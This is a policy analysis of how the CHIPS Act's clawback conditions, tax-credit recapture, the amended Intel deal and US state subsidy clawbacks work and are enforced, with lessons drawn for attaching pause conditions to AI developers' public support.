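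That sentence would be essential in a pause condition. If a developer could repay its subsidy and resume training, the government would only have set a price for continuing. A developer with a valuable model and wealthy investors might gladly pay it.

### Recovery through the tax system

The Treasury regulates the semiconductor tax credit, as Orrick noted. Section 48D of the Internal Revenue Code provides the credit, and section 50(a)(3) contains the recapture rule. Treasury issued its final regulations in October 2024.

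The credit's ten-year ban resembles the Expansion Clawback and exempts transactions that primarily expand legacy production. A company that breaks the ban must add back 100% of the credit it received for the property concerned. If it spent $10 billion on qualifying property and received a 25% credit, a prohibited expansion in the ninth year would add $2.5 billion to that year's tax.

The company would get no reduction for eight years of compliance. This is harsher than the ordinary recapture rule for investment credits, under which the amount at risk falls by a fifth each year, so a company that sold its equipment after more than five years would owe nothing.

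The company can avoid recapture by satisfying the Treasury that it ceased or abandoned the transaction within 45 days of the Treasury's determination and notice. Congress did not limit this opportunity to plans the company had reported in advance. A company that had already begun building might therefore save its tax credit by stopping, although it would still need a waiver from Commerce to keep its grant.

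The larger difference is who has to act. A company keeps its grant until the Secretary opens a review, finds a breach and decides against a waiver. The tax rule increases the company's tax for the year of the transaction, and the company must report the increase on its own return. If it does not, the Internal Revenue Service can assess the missing tax after an audit. Interest generally runs from the date the tax was due, so a company that hid the transaction would also owe interest for the time it kept the money.

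The tax rule also has no equivalent of the mitigation agreement. This shields recovery from some of the political pressure on a Secretary who wants a factory finished, but it prevents a sensible compromise over a minor breach. The company has a better route to court, since it can generally contest a tax assessment in the Tax Court before paying.

A company with both a grant and a tax credit could face two reviews of the same plant. Commenters asked Commerce and the Treasury to create a joint tribunal, but Commerce said only that it would consider the idea. The two departments aligned their definitions as far as they could but kept separate procedures. Even if Commerce waived repayment of a grant under a mitigation agreement, the company might still owe the Treasury its whole tax credit.

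A government could attach a pause condition to a tax credit in the same way, and no minister would have to decide whether to punish a favoured company. But the developer would have to judge for itself whether it had met the trigger when it filed its tax return, so the method would suit a limit on computing power better than a test of dangerous capabilities.

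## How breaches would be detected

Commerce cannot recover money from the chipmaker in the example until it learns about the extension in China. Commerce relies mainly on the company to report its own plans. If the company does not report the extension, Commerce has to learn about it from someone else or investigate.

### What a recipient must disclose

A company must give notice of any significant transaction that "may" involve a material expansion, so a company near its limit must report a project even if it expects to finish slightly below that limit. But the company still makes the first judgement, because it calculates its own capacity and decides whether a project comes close.

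The chief executive's certificate should make that judgement more careful. The federal law against false statements covers everything a company tells Commerce under the guardrails, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. A prosecutor could use that law against an executive who certified an increase of 60,000 wafer starts while planning 100,000. An executive who filed nothing would be harder to convict, because the prosecutor would have no signed figure to disprove.

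The record-keeping rules have a similar weakness. The Department of Commerce first proposed that recipients keep records of all significant transactions, but narrowed this after companies complained about the burden. Recipients must now keep records only of transactions that involve a material expansion, during the ten-year term and for seven years after the transaction. A company that considered its expansion too small to count as material would have no special duty to keep the paperwork until Commerce opened a review.

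Under the U.S. Code, Commerce can request whatever records it needs to check compliance with the expansion ban, and a company must agree to this before receiving an award. But an official has to decide to make the request. The regulation doesn't require regular inspections or a yearly report on capacity in China, although Commerce can add such terms to an individual agreement.

Breaches of the Technology Clawback would be harder to find. The regulation requires recipients to give advance notice of expansions, but not of planned research projects or licences. One commenter warned that China could "easily create small, not genuinely independent R&D entities", and that the government would need more resources to keep its lists of foreign entities up to date. Commerce responded to such concerns by saying it expected recipients to investigate their partners with appropriate diligence, which leaves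 the checking to the company that would lose its grant if a partner turned out to be forbidden.

### Tips from outsiders

The Secretary can open a review using any available information, and Commerce accepts tips from anyone by email. These tips could be important for detecting breaches. The Commerce inspector general's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) cites a study in which tips exposed 43% of 1,921 fraud cases. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers, suppliers and competitors.

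Those cases involved fraud in general, but a chip plant has the same kinds of witnesses. Builders, equipment suppliers and rival chipmakers might know about a new cleanroom. But they may have little reason to report it. An engineer at the Chinese plant would first have to know that an American grant agreement restricted the work, and the regulation offers informants no reward and no protection from retaliation.

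### What Commerce expected monitoring to cost

When it issued the regulation in 2023, the Department of Commerce expected few notices, because at most a handful of likely applicants had plants they might want to expand. To be cautious, it budgeted for ten a year. It assumed that four officials would each spend 20 hours on every notice, at $137 an hour including overheads:

10 notices × 4 officials × 20 hours × $137 = $109,600

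Commerce rounded the annual cost of this work to $110,000. The work would take 800 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job, in a programme with $39 billion to spend.

Commerce also estimated that a company would need two hours to prepare a notice, since it would already have the basic information. This seems optimistic, because a company that claims the exception for legacy chips must document where customers use the final products, and Commerce told companies to develop better tracking for that purpose.

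The $110,000 covers only the review of notices that companies send. Commerce gave no figure for finding companies that send none, though it expected any monitoring costs to be limited. It predicted few violations, if any, because a company would risk both its award and its reputation. It also thought an expansion would probably be noticed. New capacity requires expensive equipment and takes several years to start operating, and the trade press closely follows investment in chip plants.

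That argument is good for new factories but weaker for an extension to an existing plant, because a reporter could see the new building but not tell whether it added 60,000 wafer starts or 65,000. The reporter would also need to know the baseline in the company's agreement. Joint research may leave nothing to see, and an AI developer that kept training a model in an existing data centre would present much the same problem.

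### Fewer staff and no audit of the China conditions

Commerce OIG reports that the CHIPS Program Office, which manages the awards, lost more than half of its employees in 2025 during government-wide staff cuts. In May 2024, the inspector general had found that NIST had exceeded its hiring goals for the programme but had no comprehensive workforce plan, according to Commerce OIG's *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*.

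The cuts came soon after the office took on most of its work. Commerce announced 18 of its first 20 awards, worth up to $30.5 billion, in the nine weeks to 17 January 2025. Commerce OIG warned that finalising so many agreements so quickly increased the risk of insufficient due diligence, compliance gaps and later amendments.

The staffing figure covers the whole office, so the team responsible for the guardrails may have shrunk by either more or less than half. Even a small team could probably review ten notices a year. The search for unreported breaches is more vulnerable to cuts, because Commerce has a deadline for answering a notice but none for starting an investigation.

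Other agencies may make up for some of this. Commerce officials told GAO that they coordinated with Justice Department programmes to monitor recipients for national security threats. Some award agreements also encourage companies to build relationships with the FBI and share information. These arrangements may be better at catching a foreign partner that steals technology than a recipient that deliberately expands its own plant.

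Congress asked for audits relevant to the China conditions. According to Commerce OIG, the inspector general must assess whether companies received enough guidance about violations, whether the Secretary notified Congress of violations on time, and whether the Secretary sufficiently reviewed companies that used the exceptions.

But the first of the required audits, which began in February 2025, examines whether recipients were eligible for their awards, including matters such as their investment commitments, finances and measures against counterfeiting. In its summary of the audit office's reports for the six months to March 2026, Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists the census, cybersecurity, weather satellites, broadband and financial management as topics, but not CHIPS.

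GAO has followed the programme more closely, but for other purposes. The U.S. Code requires it to review the number of awards, how the programme is run and the results of the projects, but does not require it to review the China conditions. Its December 2025 report covered project timelines, project selection and award sizes. Its August 2026 audit covered milestones, links to other federal programmes and research spending.

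GAO's *Department of Commerce, National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2024) examines only whether NIST followed the required steps in issuing the guardrail regulation. In a separate review of fraud controls, GAO recommended that Commerce document its use of recovery audits for the CHIPS fund, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Recovery audits look for improper payments, so they would not normally reveal a new production line in China.

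GAO had published no audit of compliance with the China conditions by August 2026, and there is no sign of one from the inspector general up to March. Commerce may have carried out its own checks without announcing them. Outsiders have no independent finding on whether recipients have complied.

### Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC in China

Three recipients have especially large plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK hynix makes memory chips in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing and Shanghai.

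By January 2025, Commerce had awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding and $5 billion in loans, according to Commerce OIG. SK hynix's award was much smaller, at $458 million plus a $500 million loan, but the Expansion Clawback still applies to it because Congress set no minimum award.

Little public information exists about what the three companies have built in China since their awards. GAO's reports track their American projects. South Korean newspapers reported in early 2025 that Samsung was converting production lines in Xi'an to newer flash memory with more layers. If Samsung did this in its existing buildings, the Expansion Clawback allows the upgrade. An investigator would need each plant's baseline and present capacity to establish whether any of the three companies has exceeded its limit.

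#### The overlap with export controls

Even without the guardrails, these companies could not expand freely. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment to China but gave the three companies special permission to keep supplying their plants there. In August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, announced that it would withdraw Samsung's and SK hynix's standing permissions at the end of the year. It said it intended to license equipment for running existing plants but not for expanding or upgrading them. TSMC's permission for Nanjing ended at the same time.

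The guardrails and export controls overlap by design. The Department of Commerce set its limits for legacy memory chips at the same levels as export controls. It also suggested that the Technology Clawback could reasonably cover any joint research or licensing that would require an export licence. A company that obeyed export law would therefore avoid some of the conduct for which it could lose its grant.

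Export controls may also help Commerce detect breaches. A company that needs a licence to send machines to Xi'an must tell the department about them first, and an unusually large order could lead officials to ask about capacity. This would work only if the export-control officials shared what they knew with the much smaller CHIPS office.

The overlap is incomplete, however. Commerce pointed out that recipients may have operations abroad that export rules do not cover. Those rules also focus on advanced technology, while the Expansion Clawback limits the growth of legacy plants too. A company could perhaps buy all the equipment for a large legacy plant without an American licence and still lose its grant for building the plant.

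### What an absence of cases would show

By July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no CHIPS award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced, so no company was publicly known to have lost its manufacturing award over its conduct in China. GAO and the inspector general have not reported any guardrail cases either, but they were not looking for them.

Earlier steps in the process could easily remain secret. A notice or a review does not change the size of an award, and the U.S. Code keeps the company's records largely confidential. If the chipmaker in the example reported its planned extension, learned that it was prohibited and abandoned it, there might be no violation to report to Congress. The public might then never learn that the clawback had worked as Congress intended.

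It is also early. A company that began a forbidden factory on the day it signed might still be installing the equipment.

An absence of public cases is only weak evidence that recipients are complying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight recipients could expand in China and each has a 10% chance of committing a breach in the first two years. If half of all breaches become public, each company has a 5% chance of producing a public case, and the chance that none of the eight does is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If all eight were certain to comply, the chance would be 100%. An observer who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely would, after two years without a public case, raise the probability that all eight were certain to comply from 50% to only about 60%.

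There are at least four explanations for such a record, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The clawback deters companies | Recipients cancel plans for China after signing, while similar companies without awards go ahead |
| Companies do not want to expand | Recipients had no such plans before the Act, and similar companies without awards also hold back |
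| Export controls prevent expansion | Recipients apply for equipment licences and Commerce refuses them, or investment resumes when the controls are relaxed |
| Breaches go undetected | Independent measurements show more capacity than the agreements allow |

Several of these could be true at once. The risk of losing its $4.7 billion award might deter Samsung from building a new plant, and export controls might prevent it from enlarging an old one. SK hynix has much less to lose, so its restraint would be weaker evidence of deterrence unless the company had a clear opportunity to expand.

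Legacy plants offer the best way to separate the effect of deterrence from that of export controls. If a recipient could legally buy the equipment for a profitable new legacy plant, but gave up the project because less than 85% of its output would serve the Chinese market, export controls could not explain the decision. Internal investment papers would be the most direct evidence. Comparing recipients with chipmakers that received no award would also help, though few companies are similar enough for a clean test.

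The change in export policy allows a second, weaker test of deterrence. During 2025, Samsung and SK hynix had both signed their CHIPS agreements and still held their standing permissions to import equipment, so the Expansion Clawback restrained them more that year than after the permissions ended. A plan that either company dropped in early 2025 would therefore be better evidence of deterrence than one it dropped in 2026. But one year is short compared with the time it takes to plan a chip plant.

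If export controls account for most of the restraint shown by CHIPS Act subsidy recipients, their record gives little reason to think that a clawback could enforce an AI pause without a separate law to support it.

Commerce could look for undetected breaches by choosing a few Chinese plants at random each year, requesting their building plans and equipment lists, and comparing them with the recorded baselines. It already has the power to demand these records. Satellite images could reveal a building that a company had left off its list, but not a new production line inside an existing building. Random selection would also let Commerce estimate how often companies break the rules, which it cannot do from tips and voluntary notices.

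Publishing the results would be harder. With fewer than ten companies affected, even a yearly count of notices, reviews and abandoned plans might reveal something about a particular recipient. Commerce could share the details with Congress's auditors in confidence, but Congress might have to amend the secrecy rule before the department could publish the totals.

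## How CHIPS awards were amended and cancelled after signature

A clawback protects the public only while its condition stays in the contract, even if Commerce detects every breach. Commerce and a recipient can amend an award whenever both agree. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Commerce amended awards to 14 companies, more than half of all recipients, according to GAO's August 2026 audit.

### Moved sites and moved deadlines

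Many of these changes were modest. Nine companies obtained new terms on workforce spending that, for example, removed a duty to provide childcare or gave them more freedom to move money between training activities. Another company got permission to build on a different plot in the same state. This was probably Amkor, a chip-packaging firm. The Congressional Research Service reports that Amkor moved its planned plant to another site in Peoria, Arizona, and postponed production from 2027 to 2028.

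Changes to deadlines matter more for a clawback. A company that misses an anticipated date loses nothing, and one that misses a due date loses one payment, but a company that misses the clawback date puts all its earlier payments at risk.

One recipient moved all three kinds of date for two projects and now expects to finish both two years later than it first agreed. A company running 18 months late on the old schedule would be six months early on the new one. The recipient told GAO that it had postponed the two projects in favor of a third, at another location, that could start production sooner. GAO does not name the company, but Micron fits the description. Micron delayed its first New York factory from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, and Commerce added $275 million to its award in June 2025.

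The new schedule may well have been a good bargain for the chip supply, but Congress had set a strict test for excusing delay. The U.S. Code requires Commerce to set target dates by the time of the award and to recover money progressively if the company misses them. The Secretary may waive recovery only after formally determining that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay, and must notify Congress of the waiver within 15 days.

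A company's choice to build somewhere else first would hardly pass that test. Commerce and the recipient did not need to pass it, because they moved the dates before the company missed them. An AI developer could ask for a similar change. If a government raised a capability threshold shortly before the developer's model reached it, there would be no breach to waive and perhaps nothing to report.

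### Milestones and payments up to April 2026

By April 2026, eleven recipients had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates and about half by their anticipated dates. Another 125 were in progress, and nine of those had passed their anticipated dates. GAO left Intel out of this count because its contract no longer had milestones.

None of the 125 unfinished milestones was due yet, so Commerce had never had to decide whether to withhold a payment from a company that missed a deadline, let alone whether to claw one back.

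Intel had received $7.865 billion of the $13.1 billion that Commerce had paid out, or about 60%. Excluding Intel, Commerce had paid about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion, or 22%. Commerce paid Intel roughly $2.2 billion before amending its contract and the other $5.7 billion afterwards, when Intel no longer had to reach any milestone to get the money. That $5.7 billion was about 43% of all the money paid under the programme.

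### How Commerce came to own part of Intel

In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act. Later that month he created an office within Commerce to run the programme and negotiate better deals than the previous administration had. In June, according to the Congressional Research Service, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that a grant worth "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate.

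Few awards met that standard. Samsung's $4.7 billion was 12.8% of the $37 billion it planned to invest in Texas. To reach 4%, it would have had to invest about $118 billion or give up more than two-thirds of its award. TSMC and Micron got below 4% by promising to invest more, but no company had publicly given up award money to do so.

Intel was in a weaker position. It had postponed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, and in July 2025 it repeated that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. It had also asked Commerce to reimburse another $850 million, which the government had not paid by June, according to *The Trump administration’s big Intel investment comes from already awarded grants*.

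On 22 August 2025, Intel agreed to give the government shares in return for money it had already won. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator three days later, sets out the terms. The government would pay the remaining $5.695 billion of the CHIPS grant early. It would also pay $3.175 billion under Secure Enclave, a related programme that supplies chips to the military and intelligence agencies. In return, Commerce would receive 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company:

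($5.695 billion + $3.175 billion) ÷ 433.3 million shares = $20.47 per share

This was less than the market price.

Intel may have had little choice. Court documents show that Commerce told the company the government's 10% stake was not open to negotiation, according to WIRED reporting cited in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). The documents come from a lawsuit by Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, against the company's board and the Commerce Department (TechSpot, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*, 2026). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

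Because Commerce still held most of the grant, it could press Intel without a breach or a clawback. A government that pays in stages can ask for new terms before each payment, and it could use that power to strengthen a pause condition. Commerce used it to obtain shares and gave up most of Intel's existing conditions in exchange.

### What Commerce gave up and what it kept

This deal kept the China guardrails and the remedies for breaching them. Both remain in the contract amendment that the two sides signed on 27 August, which Intel published with a second *Form 8-K* (2025). The share agreement discharged Intel's obligations only "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law". The common account that the deal ended Intel's clawbacks comes from Intel's press release, which announced that the "existing claw-back and profit-sharing provisions" on the $2.2 billion it had already received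 would be eliminated.

Commerce and Intel deleted the milestone schedule, the conditions for each payment, the profit-sharing clause, the reporting annex, and most of Intel's promises about how it would run its business. They also deleted Commerce's general right to demand repayment if control of the company changed. Nearly all the terms they kept have a basis in an Act of Congress.

| Condition in Intel's award | Where it came from | After August 2025 |
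|---|---|---|
| No material expansion in China | Congress | Kept, with remedies |
| No sensitive joint research or licensing with foreign entities of concern | Congress | Kept, with remedies |
| Use of the grant only for eligible purposes | Congress | Kept, with remedies |
| No more than $3 billion for one project without the President's approval | Congress | Kept as a $3 billion cap |
| Completion by a target date | Congress, with details left to Commerce | Kept in name |
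| Milestones before each payment | Negotiated | Deleted |
| Sharing of unusually high profits | Negotiated | Deleted |
| Regular progress reports | Negotiated | Deleted |

Intel originally promised that it would generally not buy back its own shares for five years. It now only has to avoid using CHIPS money for buybacks or dividends, a restriction Intel lists among the Act's continuing requirements. This limit is weak because a company can spend the grant on a factory and use its own cash to buy back shares.

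Intel also gained the right to move money between projects. Commerce had awarded $1.5 billion for Ohio and $1.29 billion for Fab 62, a factory in Arizona. Intel no longer has to spend the Ohio money in Ohio. It may assign all of it to Fab 62, because the total of $2.79 billion is still below the $3 billion cap that Congress set.

If Intel built a prohibited plant in China, Commerce could still demand the whole award, but enforcement would be harder because Commerce would now have to recover all $7.865 billion. Under the original contract, it could have withheld the unpaid $5.7 billion and would have had to recover only $2.2 billion.

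These exchanges suggest that a government that wants a pause condition to last should put it in a statute. An official under pressure to reach a deal could then loosen the reporting schedule or the payment dates, but only Congress could remove the duty to pause.

### Counting a factory as complete

The completion clawback is an awkward exception, because the amendment left it with almost no force even though Congress required it. Commerce could not easily delete the clawback, so Commerce and Intel redefined completion. Every Intel project now counts as complete once the company has paid eligible costs across all its projects equal to the full award of $7.865 billion. Intel certified that it had already done so.

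Commerce therefore considered all six projects complete on the day of the amendment, according to GAO, and no longer requires Intel to report on the old milestones. Intel was still building the Ohio factory in June 2026. The original clawback dates formally remain, but Intel would still have met them even if it abandoned the factory.

Treating a project as complete once the company has spent a sum equal to its subsidy is hard to reconcile with the U.S. Code, which tells Commerce to set dates by which "a project shall commence and complete". A factory project is not complete in any ordinary sense at that point. Commerce could answer that Congress left the word undefined, but if the department can define completion as past spending, the order to recover money for delay has little meaning.

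The new definition seems to have weakened two other conditions. Intel must keep its commitments to workers and local communities, which the Act requires, and avoid certain dealings with prohibited persons and foreign entities of concern. Both duties apply only during the "Period of Performance", which now ends on the completion date. Under a literal reading, both had expired by the time the amendment took effect. But Intel told investors that restrictions on selling control of the company to such buyers would continue, so the drafters may have overlooked this effect of the definition.

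The Expansion Clawback was harder to weaken in this way because Congress wrote many of its terms into the statute, including the ten-year term, the countries covered and the exceptions. A law that only told an agency to require a "pause" would be closer to the completion clawback. The agency and a developer could later agree that stopping one training run counted as a pause, even if the developer moved the same chips to another run.

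### The government as a shareholder

When a government punishes a company it owns shares in, those shares lose some of their value. If Commerce recovered $7.865 billion from Intel, the company would be worth roughly that much less, and the government's 9.9% holding would lose about $780 million. The Treasury would still be about $7.1 billion better off.

The calculation would change if the finding frightened customers or investors and the shares fell much further. The government's holding was worth about $61 billion when the share price peaked in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). The table shows how far the shares would have to fall for the loss on the holding to cancel a full recovery.

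| Date | Value of the government's shares | Fall that would cancel the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (purchase) | $8.9 billion | 88% |
| 22 June 2026 | $61 billion | 13% |
| 15 July 2026 | $44.6 billion | 18% |
| 6 November 2026 | $24 billion | 33% |

A chipmaker's shares could plausibly fall 13% after the government accused it of breaching a national-security condition, but a fall of 88% is much less plausible. The more the government's stake in Intel gains, the more the government risks by enforcing the contract. The political risk may matter more than the financial one, because an administration that presents the stake as a triumph would be reluctant to announce that Intel had broken the rules.

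The shares also gave the government little influence. Intel describes the holding as passive, with no board seat or information rights. Commerce must vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions, such as votes on breaking the share agreement or ending Intel's relationship with the government. Commerce also deleted the reporting annex, so it knew less about Intel's factories as a large shareholder than it had as a grant-maker.

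#### Warrants as a penalty

Commerce did get one new way to discourage an unwanted sale. If Intel's ownership of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, the government may buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. This right, called a warrant, lasts five years. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, described the government's stake as an incentive to keep control of the foundry (Singh and Shepardson, 2025, *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department*).

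At the July 2026 share price of $102.99, the warrants would have given the government a profit of about $20 billion if Intel had sold the foundry:

($102.99 − $20) × 240.5 million shares ≈ $20 billion

Intel's other shareholders would have borne the cost, because the government would have received new shares at a fifth of their price. Commerce would not have had to recover money that Intel had already spent. But the warrants are worth nothing if the shares trade below $20, and Intel would be most likely to sell its foundry if it were struggling.

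The same feature could be useful when applied to an AI developer. If the developer refused to pause a model and investors expected large profits from it, the developer's share price would rise, and so would the penalty.

#### The case for the exchange and the case against it

The administration argued that taxpayers had been giving the money away and would now get something for it. President Trump called the agreement "a great Deal for America" (The Nightly, *Intel says Trump deal has risks for shareholders, international sales*) and claimed the United States had paid nothing for the shares. Intel pointed out that taxpayers were buying at a discount and could share in its success. It also argued that removing the clawback would make the government's money permanent capital, which a company planning factories years ahead can use more freely.

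The deal has done well as an investment so far. In early November, even after Intel's shares had fallen, the holding was worth more than two and a half times its purchase price. But the government exchanged $8.9 billion for the shares, so the claim that it paid nothing is wrong. Taxpayers could still have kept some of that money, because Intel had yet to earn most of its CHIPS grant by reaching milestones, and Commerce could have kept the Ohio money if the company had cancelled that factory.

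Senator Elizabeth Warren made this point in a letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She wrote that Intel no longer had to build its planned factories, that the government had gained no independent voice in the company, and that taxpayers had taken on a very risky investment. She did not object to public shareholdings as such, and in 2022 had co-sponsored an amendment that would have required Commerce to obtain shares, warrants or senior debt in return for CHIPS grants.

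Warren's warning about the investment looks too pessimistic so far, and her claim that the deal had "no meaningful strings attached" overlooked the China guardrails and the foundry warrants. She was right about the factories. The government chose to give up control over construction in this deal, since it could have taken shares and kept the milestones.

Some bankers and lawyers thought the CHIPS Act might not let the government convert grants into shares. In its filing on the share agreement, Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could later decide that all or part of the deal was void.

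Commerce has since made shareholdings part of other awards. A second existing recipient agreed to give it a warrant, and newer recipients offered equity from the start. GAO found that USA Rare Earth, for example, provided shares worth $277 million for a grant of the same size. A government might ask AI developers for shares in return for computing power. If it wanted the developers to pause, it would be safer for a separate agency with no responsibility for the investment to decide when the trigger had occurred.

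### Awards lost without a breach

In August 2025, the month of the Intel exchange, Commerce cancelled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit, to run a national centre for semiconductor research. The award was almost as large as Intel's, and Commerce did not allege that Natcast had broken a condition. Natcast had already recruited 200 member companies and academic institutions and awarded $825 million for a laboratory in New York to work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for printing the smallest circuits.

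Commerce told Natcast that the award was void, citing a law that bars agencies from establishing a corporation to act as an agency without specific authorisation from Congress. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had earlier advised that Natcast's creation was lawful, but it reversed that advice after finding errors in its reasoning. Because Commerce considered the agreement invalid, it did not think it had to follow its termination terms.

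Natcast dismissed all its staff and closed in September. Commerce recovered most of what it had paid, probably because Natcast still held most of the money, but lost $64.1 million that had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases. GAO estimated that the change of approach also wasted at least two years of planning.

The legal argument was unusual and would not apply to an established private company such as Samsung. But other research awards ended on more ordinary grounds. In December 2025 Commerce terminated a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, another nonprofit, "for convenience", meaning Commerce did not have to show fault. Officials told GAO that the award did not match the administration's priorities.

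One recipient of a $100 million award for research on chip packaging did what its agreement required but was not paid for all of it. Commerce paid it $11.3 million for milestones completed up to April 2025, then nothing for those it completed over the next ten months. The recipient stopped work in February 2026.

In all, Commerce cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion. No manufacturing recipient is publicly known to have lost its award in this way, so chipmakers may still believe their grants are safe if they comply. An AI developer offered public money or computing power might be less sure. If it thought there was a 30% chance of losing a $1 billion benefit whatever it did, obeying the pause condition would protect only $700 million of expected value, so it would have less reason to pause than if compliance guaranteed the full benefit.

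The Natcast decision raises another problem for a pause obligation. If a government or a court found that an agency had no authority to make an award, the developer might have to return the money but could also argue that its duty to pause had never been valid. A separate law imposing the duty would keep the duty in force even if the funding agreement was found invalid.

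## Clawbacks in US state incentives and European state aid

The CHIPS programme has had no public recoveries over conduct in China, so it offers little evidence about what happens when a government asks for its money back. American states have far more experience. From the mid-1980s, cities and states sued companies, including General Motors, that had accepted subsidies and then moved or cut the jobs. Many governments responded by writing clawbacks into their programmes. In Europe, an outside body can order a government to recover aid even when the government would rather not.

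Most state conditions require a company to create or keep jobs, which states can check against payroll records. A duty to stay out of China or to stop training a model is much harder to check. If states struggle to enforce job targets, a pause condition will probably be harder to enforce.

### How common clawbacks are, and how often states use them

In *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues (2012) examined 238 major programmes costing a total of more than $11 billion a year across all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They worked for Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that campaigns for clawbacks. They read the laws and regulations behind each programme, asked the responsible agency to confirm their reading, and scored the programme on reporting, verification and penalties.

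Under 124 programmes (52%), agencies could claw back money already paid. Under another 54, they could only reduce or cancel future benefits. A further 41 programmes paid only after the company had met its obligations, and 19 had no penalty.

Checking was less thorough than the number of penalties suggests. Companies had to report their results under 215 programmes. Agencies independently verified the reports under 148 of these, for example by comparing them with unemployment insurance records, and relied on the companies' reports alone under the other 67.

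Of the 178 programmes with penalties, 84 also had exceptions or made the penalty depend on an official's discretion. Ten excused companies during a general economic downturn and nine excused companies that had made a good-faith effort, and a company that closes a factory can usually claim one or the other.

The researchers also planned to measure how often agencies imposed penalties, but they had to give up. Many agencies said they had no data or refused to share it. Some officials seemed to exaggerate how strict they were, while others seemed to understate it to avoid frightening businesses. Only 14 programmes published the names of the companies they had penalised.

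The amount states recovered varied widely from case to case. Dell closed a computer plant in North Carolina about five years after winning a subsidy package worth up to $280 million, most of which it had not yet received. The company repaid about $27.5 million but refused to return an estimated $6 million in state tax credits. Evergreen Solar closed a factory in Massachusetts after receiving $21 million in grants, and the state expected to recover only $3 million.

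There is better evidence on how often companies keep their promises. In *When Do Firms Deliver on the Jobs They Promise* (Duke University, 2022), Dong, Raghunandan and Rajgopal studied subsidies that states awarded to publicly traded American companies between 2004 and 2015, and found that 63% met their job targets. They think the true share is probably lower, because they could study only awards with published results, which tend to perform better.

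The study also found that companies that had donated to state campaigns were 14 to 16 percentage points less likely to meet their targets if they received the subsidy in a re-election year. A politician who gives a subsidy for political reasons may also be reluctant to take it back, although the study did not test that.

### What Ohio did about missed targets

Ohio has published unusually detailed records of what happens after a company fails to meet the terms of its award. A 2021 law requires an annual check of the awards by the state auditor, an elected official outside the development department that grants them. The auditor must report any breach to the attorney general, who "may pursue" whatever recovery the law allows, according to FindLaw's *Ohio Revised Code*.

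The Ohio Auditor of State reported in 2022 that companies had missed a commitment on half of the 78 job-creation tax credits under review. By 2025 the figure was 36 of 55, or 65%, according to the auditor's *Independent Accountant's Report on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures*. This is a strict measure. One company that created 98% of its promised jobs and nearly four times its promised payroll counted as non-compliant, as did companies that created no jobs.

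Auditors also compared 14 of the companies' annual reports with supporting records. Eight matched, four did not, and the auditors received no records for the other two. An agency that accepted the reports without checking would have relied on six whose figures the auditors could not confirm.

The same report follows up 92 tax credits from 2021 to 2023 that earlier audits had found non-compliant. Grouping the department's responses gives this result:

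| What the department did | Number of credits |
|---|---|
| Ended the credit and demanded money back | 5 |
| Ended the credit without demanding money back | 4 |
| Lowered the credit's rate or shortened its term | 31 |
| Changed only the target or the deadline | 2 |
| Took no action | 50 |

The five demands totaled about $2.16 million, including $1.5 million demanded from one company, Inogen. The department gave reasons for doing nothing in some of the other 50 cases, such as "substantial compliance" or, in one case, adverse market conditions. Auditors still concluded that it had failed to follow up, or had not fully corrected the problem, in 39 of the 92.

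The department says in its defence that it had often paid little or nothing. A spokesman told Signal Ohio (*Most job creation tax credits failed to create Ohio jobs as promised*) that the credit is "performance based", because a company earns it as a percentage of the payroll it adds. Truepill, an online pharmacy, promised 120 jobs with a payroll of $6.2 million and was to receive 1.483% of that, or about $92,000 a year. The audit found no new jobs or payroll, so by the department's account there would have been no credit to recover.

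This is a good answer for companies that hired nobody, so the figure of five recoveries in 92 cases understates how well Ohio protected its money. It is less convincing for companies that hired some of the promised workers, because they collected a credit at a rate the state had offered for a larger project. The spokesman would not say what happens to those companies.

Loans differ because the borrower receives the money at the start. The department took no action against 19 of 20 borrowers that had missed their commitments. Most were still making their loan payments, so Ohio could expect to recover its money but not to get the jobs. It forgave one of the loans, to the village of Greenfield, in 2024.

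Ohio shows the limits of relying on an outside enforcer who can only report violations. In the Ohio Auditor of State's *Report Shows Lack of Compliance Among Companies that Received State Loans* (2025), Auditor Keith Faber complained that Ohioans lose money if nobody holds companies to their loan agreements. But Faber cannot collect a debt, and the attorney general has no duty to try. An outside enforcer of an AI pause condition would need the power to withdraw the support.

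### Rewritten contracts in Texas

Recovery may also be low because officials and companies changed the companies' promises before they were broken. Nonprofit Quarterly describes research by Nathan Jensen and Calvin Thrall on the Texas Enterprise Fund, which has given companies cash grants in return for jobs since 2003. In November 2017, Jensen and Thrall requested the applications and contracts for every grant. Texas law let the companies object to the release, and they did so for 45 of the 164 contracts.

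By 2017, 61 companies had made clawback or similar payments to Texas, and the governor's office listed these payments on its website. But the state had also amended 56 contracts without announcing it. Jensen and Thrall obtained 48 of these amendments.

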